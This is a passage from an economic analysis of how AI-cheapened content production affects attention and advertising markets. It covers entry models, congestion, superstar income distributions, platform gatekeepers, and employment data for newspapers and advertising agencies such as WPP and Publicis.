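Each person in the model looks at all the titles, and at the option of choosing none, and picks whichever gives the most satisfaction, or utility. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, apply the model to radio stations, which they group by format, such as rock, country or news. A listener's utility from a station is

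δ + ν + (1 − σ)ε.

Here δ is the station's average appeal, ν is the listener's taste for the format, and ε is the listener's taste for the particular station. σ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, the last term almost vanishes, so someone who likes rock has little reason to prefer one rock station to another with the same average appeal. A new rock station then takes nearly all its listeners from existing rock stations. When σ is close to 0, each station has its own appeal, and a new one can attract people who did not listen before.

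If N equally appealing titles form a single group, the number of people who choose one of them, divided by the number who choose none, is proportional to N to the power (1 − σ). It follows that the fraction of a new title's sales that is market expansion is

(1 − σ) × s₀,

where s₀ is the share of people who currently choose none. If 90% of people choose none and σ is 0.5, then 45% of the new title's sales are new to the market and it takes the other 55% from rivals.

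The nested logit can be combined with the entry model. The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in the cost per title, assuming that 10% of people buy at the start and that revenue per sale is constant.

| σ | Market expansion in a new title's sales at the start | Number of titles after the fall in cost | Revenue pool after the fall in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 91 times as many | 9.1 times as large |
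| 0.5 | 45% | 42 times as many | 4.2 times as large |
| 0.8 | 18% | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as large |
| close to 1 | almost none | 10 times as many | unchanged |

The bottom row shows the fixed pool. In the other rows the pool grows, and employment grows in proportion if the wage and labour's share of the pool don't change. Revenue per title still falls tenfold in every row, because people keep making titles until each earns no more than its new cost. Market growth therefore helps the workforce as a whole but doesn't help a writer whose costs are still $10,000.

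Radio provides some of the best evidence on how much business new entrants take from existing firms. Listeners pay nothing, and stations sell their attention to advertisers. A new station that draws its audience mostly from other stations may cover its costs while adding very little for advertisers. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated that excessive entry cost American stations and advertisers 45% of the industry's revenue. Their model treated all stations as alike and implied that there were about four times as many as would be efficient. When Berry and colleagues allowed for differences in format and quality, using data on 163 local markets in 2001, the estimate fell to about twice as many, because much of what had looked like duplication was variety.

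Neither figure counts the benefit to listeners. Berry and Waldfogel calculate that the number of stations would have been about right if an extra hour of listening were worth about 14 cents to the listener, a little over three times the 4.5 cents that advertisers paid for it. That doesn't seem like much for an hour of music, but Berry and colleagues valued listening in several ways and still thought there were probably too many stations. The costs that economists count as waste include the pay of everyone who works at a redundant station. A market with a lot of business stealing may therefore employ more people than a well-planned one would, and it is not obvious that cheaper production would change this.

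The radio data also show why a larger audience does not bring in proportionately more money. Berry and colleagues estimate that advertisers' demand for listeners has an elasticity of about 2. If listening doubles, stations have to cut the price they charge advertisers per listener by about 29% to sell the whole audience, so revenue rises by only about 41%.

### When more titles make good ones harder to find

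Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 titles on sale would please a reader who picks at random. The reader finds a good one every ten tries on average. Another 90,000 titles then appear, of which 1,000 would also please this reader. There are now twice as many good titles, but finding one takes an average of 50 tries. Economists call this congestion, because each extra title makes the others harder to find, much as an extra car on a busy road slows the other cars.

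Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, represent congestion by subtracting a penalty from every buyer's utility. The penalty is

β × ln(1 + ηD),

where D is the volume of AI-made content, η is a scaling constant and β measures how much the clutter bothers people. With β and η both equal to 1, a rise in D from 0 to 9 costs every buyer 2.3 units of utility, and anyone who was gaining less than that from buying leaves the market. When β is 0.5, total welfare rises steadily as AI content spreads. At higher values it rises and then falls, and from about 2.5 the fall is steep. Zhang and Zhang therefore favour a tax on the volume of AI content.

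Their argument depends on β, which they choose rather than measure. They also assume that clutter bothers everyone equally and that people can avoid it only by no longer buying. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) make congestion depend on how much cheaper and better the AI is. This seems more realistic, since a large number of good pictures is less of a nuisance than the same number of bad ones.

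Most readers choose books using reviews, bestseller lists and search engines rather than at random. In a version of the attention model by Falkinger, people look only at the first few items in a ranked list. If the ranking is accurate, the 89,000 new titles that this reader would dislike take up none of the reader's attention, because they never reach the top. But the number of places at the top is fixed, which makes a high ranking a positional good. Sellers then have the same reason as the rivals in a contest to put whatever they save on production into getting a high ranking.

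Where filtering fails, clutter can shrink the pool, which is worse than if the pool had stayed fixed. If clutter drives away a fifth of the spending, a $100 million pool falls to $80 million. At $1,000 per title, the market still has eight times as many titles as before, but a fifth less money to pay the people who make them.

### Hours and money

How fixed the pool of attention is depends first on people's time. The main American source on time use is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025, respondents spent an average of 5.16 hours a day on leisure and sports, and only 16 minutes reading.

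Video took 2 hours and 37 minutes, just over half of all leisure time, according to PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*. The figure comes from an analysis of the same survey by VAB, a trade body for video advertising, which found that video's share was above half for the fourth year in a row.

Surveys that count each medium separately give much larger totals. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports Ampere Analysis's finding that British and American adults spend about 11 hours a day with media. EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025) forecasts nearly 13 hours for Americans. Both totals count an hour of using a phone in front of the television as two hours. People can therefore fit more media into the same time, but each programme or post then gets less of their attention. A third of the YouTube users in Ampere's study said they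 put it on when they wanted something in the background.

New media seem to redistribute attention more than they increase it. Boik, Greenstein and Prince (2016), in *The Empirical Economics of Online Attention*, studied American households' browsing between 2008 and 2013, when online options grew enormously. Households changed which sites they visited, but they spread their time across sites, and concentrated it within them, much as before. This is good evidence for a fixed pool of attention, though only online and only up to 2013. Not all media draw on the same pool, however. Oh Lam, in *Where Does the Time Go?*, used four years of household browsing records and found that social media and streaming compete for people's time, while social media and news complement each other. A large increase in social media posts could therefore hurt streaming services and help newspapers.

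Spending on media can grow even when attention does not, because people and advertisers can pay more for the same hour. In 1972 the communication scholar Maxwell McCombs, building on an idea from the newspaper executive Charles Scripps, proposed that consumers and advertisers together spend a roughly constant share of income on the mass media. American spending from 1929 to 1968 fitted this fairly well, even though television arrived during the period. Later tests were less favourable. In 1991 William Wood and Sharon O'Hare found that American consumers began spending a larger share of their income on media once they could buy cable television and video recorders.

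These results suggest that a new kind of product can enlarge the pool more easily than more products of an existing kind. For example, a story that responds to its reader might enlarge it more than a tenfold increase in the number of novels would. Even if people spend a constant share of their income in the market, the pool grows as they get richer. Income growth of 2% a year adds 22% in a decade, which helps the people who work in the market but is much smaller than a tenfold rise in the number of titles.

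Advertising has also stayed within a fairly narrow range since the Second World War, mostly between 1% and 2.5% of American GDP, depending on the year and on what the statisticians include. EMARKETER's *Social media's audience share continues to be at odds with how marketers* (2026) puts the American market at nearly $500 billion, about 1.5% of a roughly $32 trillion economy.

Falkinger's model could explain this stability. In the model, firms' total spending on attention equals consumers' spending multiplied by the profit margin on what they buy, so it keeps pace with the economy unless margins change. If margins rise from 20% to 25% of the price, firms' spending on attention rises by a quarter.

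Advertising's share of the economy appears to be rising. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) reports that two forecasters, WPP Media and Madison and Wall, expect global advertising revenue to grow by 11% in 2026 and more slowly in 2027. If an economy grows by 5% in money terms while its advertising grows by 11%, a share of 1.5% becomes almost 1.6% within a year. An increase that fast rules out a strictly fixed pool. It is weaker evidence about the pool available to writers and video makers, because the platforms that sell the advertisements keep a large part of the money.

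### Advertising as a fight and as information

Whether advertising can keep growing depends partly on whether it increases total sales or only moves buyers between firms. On one view, firms advertise to take existing buyers from each other. If one cola maker doubles its advertising, the other has to follow, and people drink about as much cola as before. This is why Turner lists advertising among zero-sum jobs. On the other view, advertisements tell people about products and prices they would not have known about, which increases sales and makes sellers compete harder.

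The usual evidence for the first view comes from cigarettes. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies spent less on advertising for a time and their profits did not suffer, as one would expect if their campaigns had mostly cancelled each other out. The ban is an imperfect test because the health warnings that had run alongside the advertisements also largely disappeared, which probably helped sales.

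The classic evidence for the second view comes from eyeglass prices. In 1972 the economist Lee Benham compared American states that allowed opticians to advertise with states that did not, and found that people paid considerably less for glasses where advertising was legal. Low-price sellers need many customers, and they struggle to attract them if they can't advertise their prices.

Both views can be right, since buyers already know about cola and may not know which optician is cheapest. The division matters for jobs because AI makes advertisements cheaper in either case. If firms are fighting over existing buyers, they will produce more advertisements for about the same total spending. If the advertisements inform people, small firms that could not afford a campaign may start to advertise and bring new money into the market. (A shop that advertises for the first time may still be taking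 its customers from the shop next door, so the advertising market can grow even when the market for what it advertises does not.)

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, expects this kind of growth. According to PPC Land, Levie argues that AI will lead to marketing campaigns that nobody would otherwise have launched, and that American marketing jobs have increased fivefold over 50 years as technology has improved. The general pattern is plausible, but the numbers are weak because they are AI-generated estimates and don't agree with each other. A fivefold rise from "a few hundred thousand" jobs would not reach the "several million" that Levie gives for today.

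PPC Land also reports that advertising agencies want each account manager to handle 64 clients, up from 35 now. The agencies would then need 83% more clients to keep the same number of managers. The obvious new clients are small firms that have never advertised, but many of these firms can now make their own advertisements with the same AI tools. Over four million advertisers already use Meta's AI tools.

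## Superstar markets and the distribution of income among sellers

In an attention market, a small number of titles earn a great deal and most earn almost nothing. This distribution affects employment because people need a certain income to stay in a trade. The same revenue might support 1,000 people on modest incomes, or 50 rich people and many hobbyists.

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained such markets in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). Buyers do not consider several mediocre performances a substitute for one good one. One performance can also serve many people, since a recording costs about the same to make whether a thousand people hear it or a million. Better performers can therefore charge more and reach more people, so their incomes rise faster than their talent. If a singer who is 10% better charges 10% more per listener and attracts 50% more listeners, that singer earns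 65% more. Economists call the resulting concentration of income the *superstar effect*.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, puts the idea into a compact model. Actors of different talent work in theatres of different sizes, and each theatre hires one actor. Talent is worth more in a large theatre, so the best actor works in the largest, the second best in the second largest, and so on. Income is then proportional to

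1 / rᵃ, with a = (α + β) / φ,

where r is the actor's rank, α measures how unequal the theatres are, β how unequal the talent is, and φ how hard it is to perform on a large scale. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and φ is 1, so that a is 1. The top actor is 26% more talented than the tenth, works in a theatre eight times as large and earns ten times as much. If broadcasting lowers φ to 0.8, a rises to 1.25 and the top actor earns 18 times as much as the tenth, although nobody's talent has changed.

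### Dividing a fixed pool by rank

Suppose sellers divide a pool of 100 in inverse proportion to rank (a = 1), so the second earns half as much as the first and the tenth earns a tenth as much. With 100 sellers, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is 5.19, so the top seller gets 100/5.19, or 19.3. The table compares this with a market of 1,000 sellers and with a steeper division (a = 1.5). The last column gives the number of sellers who earn at least 0.5, which would be $50,000 in a pool of $10 million.

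| Division | Sellers | Top seller | Top ten together | Median seller | Sellers earning at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1 | 100 | 19.3 | 56.5 | 0.39 | 38 |
| a = 1 | 1,000 | 13.4 | 39.1 | 0.03 | 26 |
| a = 1.5 | 100 | 41.4 | 82.7 | 0.12 | 19 |
| a = 1.5 | 1,000 | 39.2 | 78.3 | 0.004 | 18 |

When a is 1, increasing the number of sellers from 100 to 1,000 reduces the top seller's income by almost a third. When a is 1.5, the same increase reduces it by only about 5%, because the newcomers rank so low that they take very little. With the original 100 sellers and the same revenue pool, raising a from 1 to 1.5 reduces the number who can make a living from 38 to 19.

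The example also shows that statistics on concentration can easily mislead. When a is 1 and the number of sellers rises from 100 to 1,000, the top seller's share falls, but the share of the top tenth rises from 56.5% to 69.3%. The top tenth now contains 100 sellers instead of ten, and most of the newcomers earn very little. A rise in the top 10%'s share may therefore reflect only the arrival of many low-earning sellers.

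### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Moshe Adler proposed in 1985 that stars may have no more talent than many unknown artists, and he restated the theory in *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005). People enjoy an artist's work more as they learn more about it, which they do by listening, talking to friends and reading the press. This is easier when other people follow the same artist. If several singers are equally good, chance will give one of them a few more fans than the rest. Other listeners then switch to that singer to have someone to talk to, and the small lead grows.

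Artists don't leave stardom entirely to chance. Authors have bought their own books to get onto the bestseller list, and musicians have bribed disc jockeys. Once a star has emerged, the public tends to conclude that the star was always better than the rivals. Adler thinks this comparison is unfair, because listeners know the star's work well and the rivals' work hardly at all.

Rosen and Adler disagree about how well a star can withstand competition. In Rosen's model, if several artists share the highest level of talent, one of them may still serve the whole market, but competition from the others pushes the price down to cost, so the star has a large audience but earns little. Even being more talented than the competition gives a star only limited protection. Adler takes an example from the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, in which two fans would each pay up to $2 for one singer's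 recording and $1 for another's, and copies cost nothing. If the better singer charges $1.50, the other can charge 25 cents and win both fans. The better singer therefore can't charge more than $1 and earns $2 in total, the same as from selling a single performance to one fan before copying was possible.

In Adler's model, a cheaper rival of equal talent cannot win over a star's fans, because they want an artist whom everyone else knows. If AI could write songs as good as a star's for almost nothing, the star's income would collapse in Rosen's model, but in Adler's most fans would stay and the new songs would compete with one another for the rest.

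### Why too many people try

Large prizes attract people who will not win them. Robert Frank and Philip Cook developed this argument in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). In an earlier essay for The American Prospect, Frank compares the fastest runner in a school of 1,001 students with the fastest in a school of 1,000. On average, the difference is imperceptible. Similarly, one more aspiring actor hardly improves the best performance that audiences see, but gives up what he or she could have produced in another job. Aspirants ignore this because they care about their own chance of winning, part of which comes at the expense of other aspirants.

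Superstar markets can attract far more aspirants than is useful. Suppose quality varies evenly from 0 to 1, the best performance is worth $10 million times its quality, and the best performer collects all of it. With N aspirants, the expected quality of the best is N/(N + 1). The 11th aspirant raises the expected value of the best performance by about $76,000, and the 101st raises it by less than $1,000. If each aspirant could earn $50,000 elsewhere, the best number of aspirants is 13. But each aspirant's expected winnings are $10 million/(N + 1), so people keep entering until there are about 200.

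As with new titles, making entry cheaper does not reduce the total that aspirants give up. If AI lowers what each one gives up to $5,000, about 2,000 people enter, and together they still give up about $10 million.

These figures assume that people know their odds. Frank thinks most are too optimistic, which would make matters worse. *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* reports a laboratory experiment that offers some support for his view. People entered a winner-take-all game substantially more often than another game with the same expected payoff. An illusion of control and the joy of winning did not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to people giving too much weight to a small chance of a large prize.

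Rosen doubted that any of this mattered much in practice. According to Adler, he argued in a review of the book that young artists and athletes soon learn their odds and leave if the odds are poor. Cheap entry could make this less likely, since someone who makes songs in the evening and keeps a day job has less reason to give up music.

### What television did to entertainers

Koenig tested Rosen's theory using the arrival of television in the United States. Top entertainers' audiences grew nearly fourfold according to the study's 2019 draft, and nearly threefold according to the February 2021 draft. The results below come from the published article, Koenig (2023), *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, with further detail from the manuscript revised for the same journal in December 2021.

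Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people. Television increased that audience about tenfold. Relayed pictures were poor and videotape did not exist until 1956, so early stations had to film live and close to their antennas. As a result, each station created its own local stars, such as the Los Angeles organist Korla Pandit.

The government decided which places got stations first, using fixed characteristics such as population, so it is unlikely that stations simply went where show business was already booming. Koenig followed actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets through the censuses of 1940 to 1970, and compared changes in places that got a station with changes in places that had none.

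A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all Americans, from about 4% to 8%. The estimated gain in the share between the 95th and 99th percentiles was half as large and might have been zero. Fewer entertainers earned between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and more were in badly paid work. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13% wherever people could receive a signal, even if no station filmed there. That estimate is compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%.

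Koenig checked whether some other local change, rather than television, had raised top entertainers' incomes and reduced entertainment jobs. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, found an error in its model of how signals spread and froze new licences for four years, so a number of places that were next in line did not get stations during that time. Another local change should have shown up in these places too, but Koenig found neither a rise in top incomes nor a loss of jobs there. Doctors, engineers and managers in the places that did get television saw no such change either. Once videotape let stations show programmes made elsewhere, the local effect on top incomes disappeared.

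Koenig's study of television is unusually good evidence that wider reach can make a few people rich while reducing the number who work in a trade. It doesn't show whether Rosen's explanation of stardom (talent) or Adler's (fame) is right. About 60% of the later television stars that Koenig traced were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940, but they could have got there through either. Television is also only a partial precedent for AI, because it gave a few people access to a huge audience without making it cheap for everyone else to put on a show.

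Wider reach also doesn't guarantee that stars receive the extra revenue it brings. Koenig found that top incomes hardly rose in places with a single station, but rose sharply where several stations competed for performers. Frank makes the same point about sport, where stars earned only a fraction of what they were worth until they were free to change teams. Stars may likewise gain little from wider reach in markets where a few platforms control access to the audience.

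### Wider reach and cheaper entry

AI widens the reach of sellers in a superstar market by dubbing and translating what they have already made, and it could in time produce a different version for each listener. It also makes entry cheaper by letting people produce a song or a video without the skill, staff or equipment they used to need.

Suppose ten countries each have 100 sellers, who divide an income pool of 100 in inverse proportion to rank. Language keeps the markets separate, and the top seller in each country earns 19.3. AI dubbing then merges them into a single market with 1,000 sellers and a pool of 1,000, where the top seller earns 134. If the ten national stars take the top ten places, six of them earn more than before and four earn less. The median seller's income in each country falls from 0.39 to about 0.27, even though these sellers have the same dubbing software as the stars.

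Cheaper entry can instead add sellers within one country without bringing in any new money. If 900 sellers join below the original 100, the top seller's income falls from 19.3 to 13.4, and the income of the seller at rank 50 again falls from 0.39 to about 0.27.

After either change, the market has 1,000 sellers and the leader takes 13.4% of it. But the leader had under 2% of the combined pool before the merger and 19.3% before the new sellers entered, so wider reach raises concentration at the top and cheaper entry lowers it. Sellers in the middle lose about 30% in either case.

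If AI also makes the division steeper, a small increase in steepness can cancel the effect of entry on the top seller. With 1,000 sellers, raising a from 1 to 1.13 brings the top seller back to 19.3, while the median seller falls to less than 0.02.

### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows

Creators already use dubbing to reach wider audiences. Fortune reported in 2023 that MrBeast (Jimmy Donaldson), the highest-paid YouTube creator, had tested dubbing on 11 of his top videos in 11 languages and replaced his separate foreign channels with a single one. YouTube says in *Unlock a world of viewers with multi-language audio* that creators who add other languages get, on average, over 25% of their watch time from them. If all of that were new viewing, it would raise their watch time by more than a third. But creators with foreign fans have the most reason to add languages, so the average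 may overstate what others would gain.

YouTube has since opened automatic dubbing to everyone. YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* reports that over 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December, a small part of the site's audience. According to PPC Land, millions of channels use the tool, so its use is not limited to stars. However, the evidence from the ten countries shows that opening the tool to everyone does not stop it from favouring stars.

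The effect of cheaper entry is clearest in music. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and creative work, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives 75,000 AI-made tracks a day. Most new music, AI-made or not, reaches few listeners. The *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, whose data supply the Billboard charts, counts 253 million tracks on streaming services, of which 88% had 1,000 streams or fewer in 2025. The number of tracks grew by 37.9 million that year, and 86% of that growth was in tracks with 100 streams or fewer. The 541,000 tracks with 1 million to 50 million streams each, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for 49.4% of all listening.

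So far, the many new tracks have changed the catalogue far more than they have changed what people listen to. Concentration at the top barely changed. The number of tracks with over a billion streams fell by two, to 29. The number with at least 10 million rose by about 11%, close to the 9.6% growth in total streaming, as would be expected if listeners had divided their attention the same way as the year before.

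AI has nevertheless produced some hits. Luminate's *2026 Midyear Report* ranks the most popular AI-assisted song 282nd in the world, with 210.7 million streams in 24 weeks. Luminate's Jaime Marconette says that individual AI tracks have "yet to make a profound, long-term impact" on listening. Music also shows that national markets can merge slowly even without a language tool. The same report finds that songs in English make up 87.1% of American streams of the 10,000 most popular tracks, down from 88.8% in 2023.

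*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) gives more direct evidence of AI's own effect, from an experiment on a video platform where producers could use AI-written titles for their videos. The titles increased viewing, helped the least skilled producers most, and lowered the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of sellers' shares. AI reduced concentration by helping weak sellers do something that strong ones already did well, which is a different mechanism from wider reach for stars or new entry. It may do the same wherever it narrows a skill gap that matters to buyers.

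By contrast, brands' payments to online creators became more concentrated as the total grew by 59% in a year, according to CreatorIQ's *Top 10% of Creators Earned 62% of Payments in 2025* (2026). The total was therefore not fixed. The rise in concentration is harder to interpret, because the top tenth's share also rises when more small creators join, and CreatorIQ does not separate the effect of AI from the general growth of creator marketing. It would help to know what the top hundred creators earned and whether they were the same people as the year before, as turnover among top-ranked books can show for publishing.

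This evidence does not clearly show whether wider reach or easier entry has had the larger effect on top sellers. The evidence that entry affects lower-ranked sellers is stronger. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied the Japanese art site Pixiv, where many illustrators draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon. Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI images cut their uploads the most. Those with more exposure to AI also avoided the tags that were common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises, apparently to spread their risk.

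## Media concentration and who keeps the savings from automation

The illustrators on Pixiv, like most musicians, video makers and news publishers, reach their audience through a site that someone else owns. When AI makes their work cheaper to produce, the site's owner strongly influences who gains, because it sets the terms of access to that audience.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the largest few firms, but it doesn't show how those firms divide that share. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index accounts for this by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 10 × 100 = 1,000. If one of them buys four others, it has 50% of the market and the index rises to 2,500 + 5 × 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated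 if its index is above 1,800.

Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Amazon take 57.6% of advertising revenue outside China (WPP Media, *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast*, 2026), up from 43.8% five years earlier (Axios, *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP*, 2026). If the three had equal shares, they would have contributed about 640 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration then and about 1,106 now. Unequal shares would contribute more. The other sellers are much smaller and add little.

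By this measure, advertising as a whole is only moderately concentrated, but the result depends on how the market is defined. An American court found in 2024 that Google handled about 89% of general web searches, and that share alone gives an index of about 7,900. A publisher that relies on visits from search depends on that market, so Amazon's presence in advertising does little to help it.

### How a gatekeeper captures the savings

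In the entry model described earlier, people keep making titles until the average title earns only what it cost to make. Suppose a video platform takes in $100 million and pays 55% of it to the makers, the share YouTube pays on ordinary videos. If a video costs $10,000 to make, the platform supports 5,500 videos. If the cost falls to $1,000, it supports 55,000. The makers still receive $55 million and the platform still keeps $45 million, so the savings all go into making more videos rather than to either of them.

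The platform can increase what it keeps to $80 million by cutting the makers' share to 20%. That share still supports 20,000 videos, far more than before the cost fell. If all the makers' revenue goes to pay at $50,000 a year each, the number of makers falls from 1,100 to 400. Before AI, the same cut would have left only 2,000 videos, and viewers might have gone elsewhere. Cheap production makes it easier for the platform to do without any one producer, which strengthens its bargaining position even if its market share does not change.

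Advertising platforms can capture savings without announcing new terms, because they sell space by auction. Suppose several florists bid for one place above the search results. Each earns $40 on an order, and one click in 40 leads to an order, so a click is worth $1. An AI tool then improves everyone's advertisements, and one click in 32 leads to an order. A click is now worth $1.25, the florists bid the price up to that amount, and the platform collects the whole gain. If only one florist had the tool, that florist could win the place for about $1 a click and keep the remaining $0.25.

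Competition between platforms limits how much of the savings they can keep, as it did when television stations had to bid against one another for entertainers. Writers whose readers would follow them to another site can also refuse bad terms. Without such alternatives, fees can stay high for a long time. Google's exchange for web advertisements kept about 20% of each sale for years. In April 2025, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised that market, and treated the fact that the fee had lasted so long as a sign of market power.

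### What happened to newspapers

Local newspapers were once gatekeepers themselves. In many American cities a single paper was the only cheap way to reach most households, so it could charge high prices for job notices, used-car listings and department-store advertisements. The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to under $9 billion in 2020, while revenue from readers stayed near $11 billion. Over the same period, Google's worldwide advertising revenue grew from $6 billion to $147 billion.

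Some of the lost revenue stayed with advertisers instead of moving to another seller. Craigslist is a website that lets people post most classified advertisements free. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that its arrival saved people who placed classified advertisements $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Buyers would also keep such savings in an ordinary competitive market.

Newsroom jobs fell with revenue. Pew counts about 71,000 newsroom employees at newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, a fall of 57%. Newspapers' combined revenue from advertising and readers fell from about $48 billion to $20 billion, or 58%. If journalists' pay had stayed the same, lost revenue would account for the whole decline in jobs. Their pay rose in money terms, so newsrooms must have taken a somewhat larger share of revenue in 2020 than in 2008. If machines had been replacing journalists, one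 would expect that share to have fallen.

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2024) provide better evidence of causation than two series falling together. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, they compare American counties that Craigslist entered at different times. After it arrived, newspapers that had relied more on classified advertisements cut more newsroom staff, with especially large cuts among editors who covered politics. Craigslist took away the revenue that paid for these editors' work without doing any of that work itself.

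Automation had already destroyed a different set of newspaper jobs. Computers replaced the printers who set type by hand and machine, and in 1974 the printers' union at two New York papers accepted the new equipment in return for lifetime job guarantees. Newspapers' advertising revenue was growing quickly at the time, so the loss of typesetting jobs came from a fall in labour's share of revenue. Automated writing has had a milder effect so far as one early case shows: when the Associated Press began to generate company earnings reports by software in 2014, it went from about 300 reports a quarter to over 3,000 and said that nobody lost a job. (Few people had been paid to write the other 2,700.)

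Online news outlets replaced only some of the lost jobs. They gained about 11,000 newsroom employees between 2008 and 2020, while newspapers lost 40,000.

### Where advertising money goes in 2026

The advertising market that newspapers lost is now growing fast. WARC, a marketing research company, forecasts that world advertising spending will grow by 11.9% in 2026 to $1.34 trillion (Podnews, *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution*, 2026). Social media accounts for about half of the forecast growth. WARC expects television advertising to grow by 1.2% and publishing advertising to shrink by 2.4% (Rijo, *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*, 2026).

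WARC estimates that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta take 59.7% of advertising spending outside China, or $659.6 billion, slightly above WPP Media's estimate. It expects them to reach $804.1 billion and 61.5% in 2028. On these figures, the three firms would take about 71% of the growth between the two years. Worldwide, including Chinese firms, five companies (Google, Meta, ByteDance, Amazon and Alibaba) take 58% of advertising spending, according to MediaNews4U (2026), and no traditional media company is among the ten largest sellers.

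These platforms increasingly make advertisements as well as show them. With Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some material about the product. The software can then write the text, alter or generate pictures, choose who sees which version, bid for the space and shift money to the versions that sell. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted to automate the whole process by the end of 2026, so that a business would need to supply only a product image and a budget.

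Each of these steps used to be somebody's job at an agency or in a marketing department. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on a campaign, of which $20,000 pays people to create and manage it and $80,000 buys advertising space. Automation cuts the labor cost to $5,000. If the company and its rivals compete for the same customers, each has reason to spend the savings on more space. If they do, total spending stays the same, but the platform's revenue rises by 19% and the money for people who make advertisements falls by 75%.

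Automation also seems to shift advertising budgets towards the largest platforms. According to the forecasters Madison and Wall, cited in Engage's *AI e pubblicità, più crescita che disruption* (2026), it favours ad buying aimed at measurable results, such as sales. Large platforms are good at this because they can observe what people do after seeing an advertisement. The analyst Brian Wieser told Axios that AI recommendations also keep people on the platforms for longer.

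Some of the platforms' growth comes from extra demand for advertising, not from savings captured from advertisers and agencies. New AI companies are spending heavily to attract customers, and WARC forecasts a 20.7% rise in advertising by technology and electronics firms. 2026 also had a World Cup, an Olympics and American elections. No published figure separates this extra demand from the money that advertisers saved on production.

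### Jobs at the large agencies

Agencies plan campaigns, make advertisements and buy space for clients. The British group WPP employed 97,388 people at the end of June 2026, down from 104,083 a year earlier, according to WPP (2026). The American group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in November 2025. Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025* (2026) reports that their combined workforce fell from 128,200 at the end of 2024 to 120,000 a year later. Both declines are 6.4%. The French group Publicis is growing and employs around 114,000 people, according to Publicis Groupe's *First Half 2026 Results* (2026).

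The accounts of WPP and Publicis show how much of the change in staff costs comes from revenue and how much from labour's share of revenue. Revenue here excludes money that agencies pass on to suppliers. Publicis includes freelancers in its staff costs.

| First half of 2026 compared with first half of 2025 | WPP | Publicis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | down 5.6% | up 1.1% |
| Staff costs | down 5.9% | down 0.3% |
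| Staff costs as a share of revenue, 2025 | 73.3% | 67.6% |
| Staff costs as a share of revenue, 2026 | 73.1% | 66.7% |

WPP's average headcount fell by 8%. Lower revenue explains most of this, and a 2.3% rise in cost per employee explains nearly all the rest. Labour's share hardly moved, falling by one percentage point excluding severance pay and bonuses, which changed a lot between the two years. WPP also spent 6.2% less on technology, so it did not simply shift its savings on staff to computing.

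Publicis looks a little more like a firm that is automating, since its revenue rose while its staff costs fell slightly. Publicis Groupe's *Half-Year Financial Report* (2026) says the group gave every employee Microsoft's Copilot assistant in January, and 99.7% were using it by the end of June. But labour's share fell by less than one percentage point, which could have many causes, including a change in the mix of work.

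The companies give AI a small part in their explanations. WPP attributes its lower staff costs to earlier cost-cutting and a restructuring programme. In WPP's *Interim Results 2026 Webcast and Conference Call Transcript* (2026), the finance chief, Joanne Wilson, attributes falling revenue to past client losses and cuts in clients' spending. The clearest mention of AI comes from Marie-Claire Barker, one of WPP's personnel chiefs. Birchall (2026) reports in *WPP’s sweeping restructure could save £500 million* that Barker said further cuts would fall mainly on human resources and finance, where the company is streamlining back-office work and automating tasks with AI.

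Omnicom's cuts follow mostly from its merger with Interpublic (IPG). Axios' *Omnicom to lay off 4,000 after IPG deal* (2025) reports that the sale of businesses would affect another 10,000 people. These people leave Omnicom's payroll but may keep their jobs, so the expected fall to about 105,000 employees, reported by Bizcommunity, overstates the job losses. Interpublic had already cut 3,200 jobs in the first nine months of 2025 after losing major accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Omnicom and IPG cut 8,200 roles pre-merger*.

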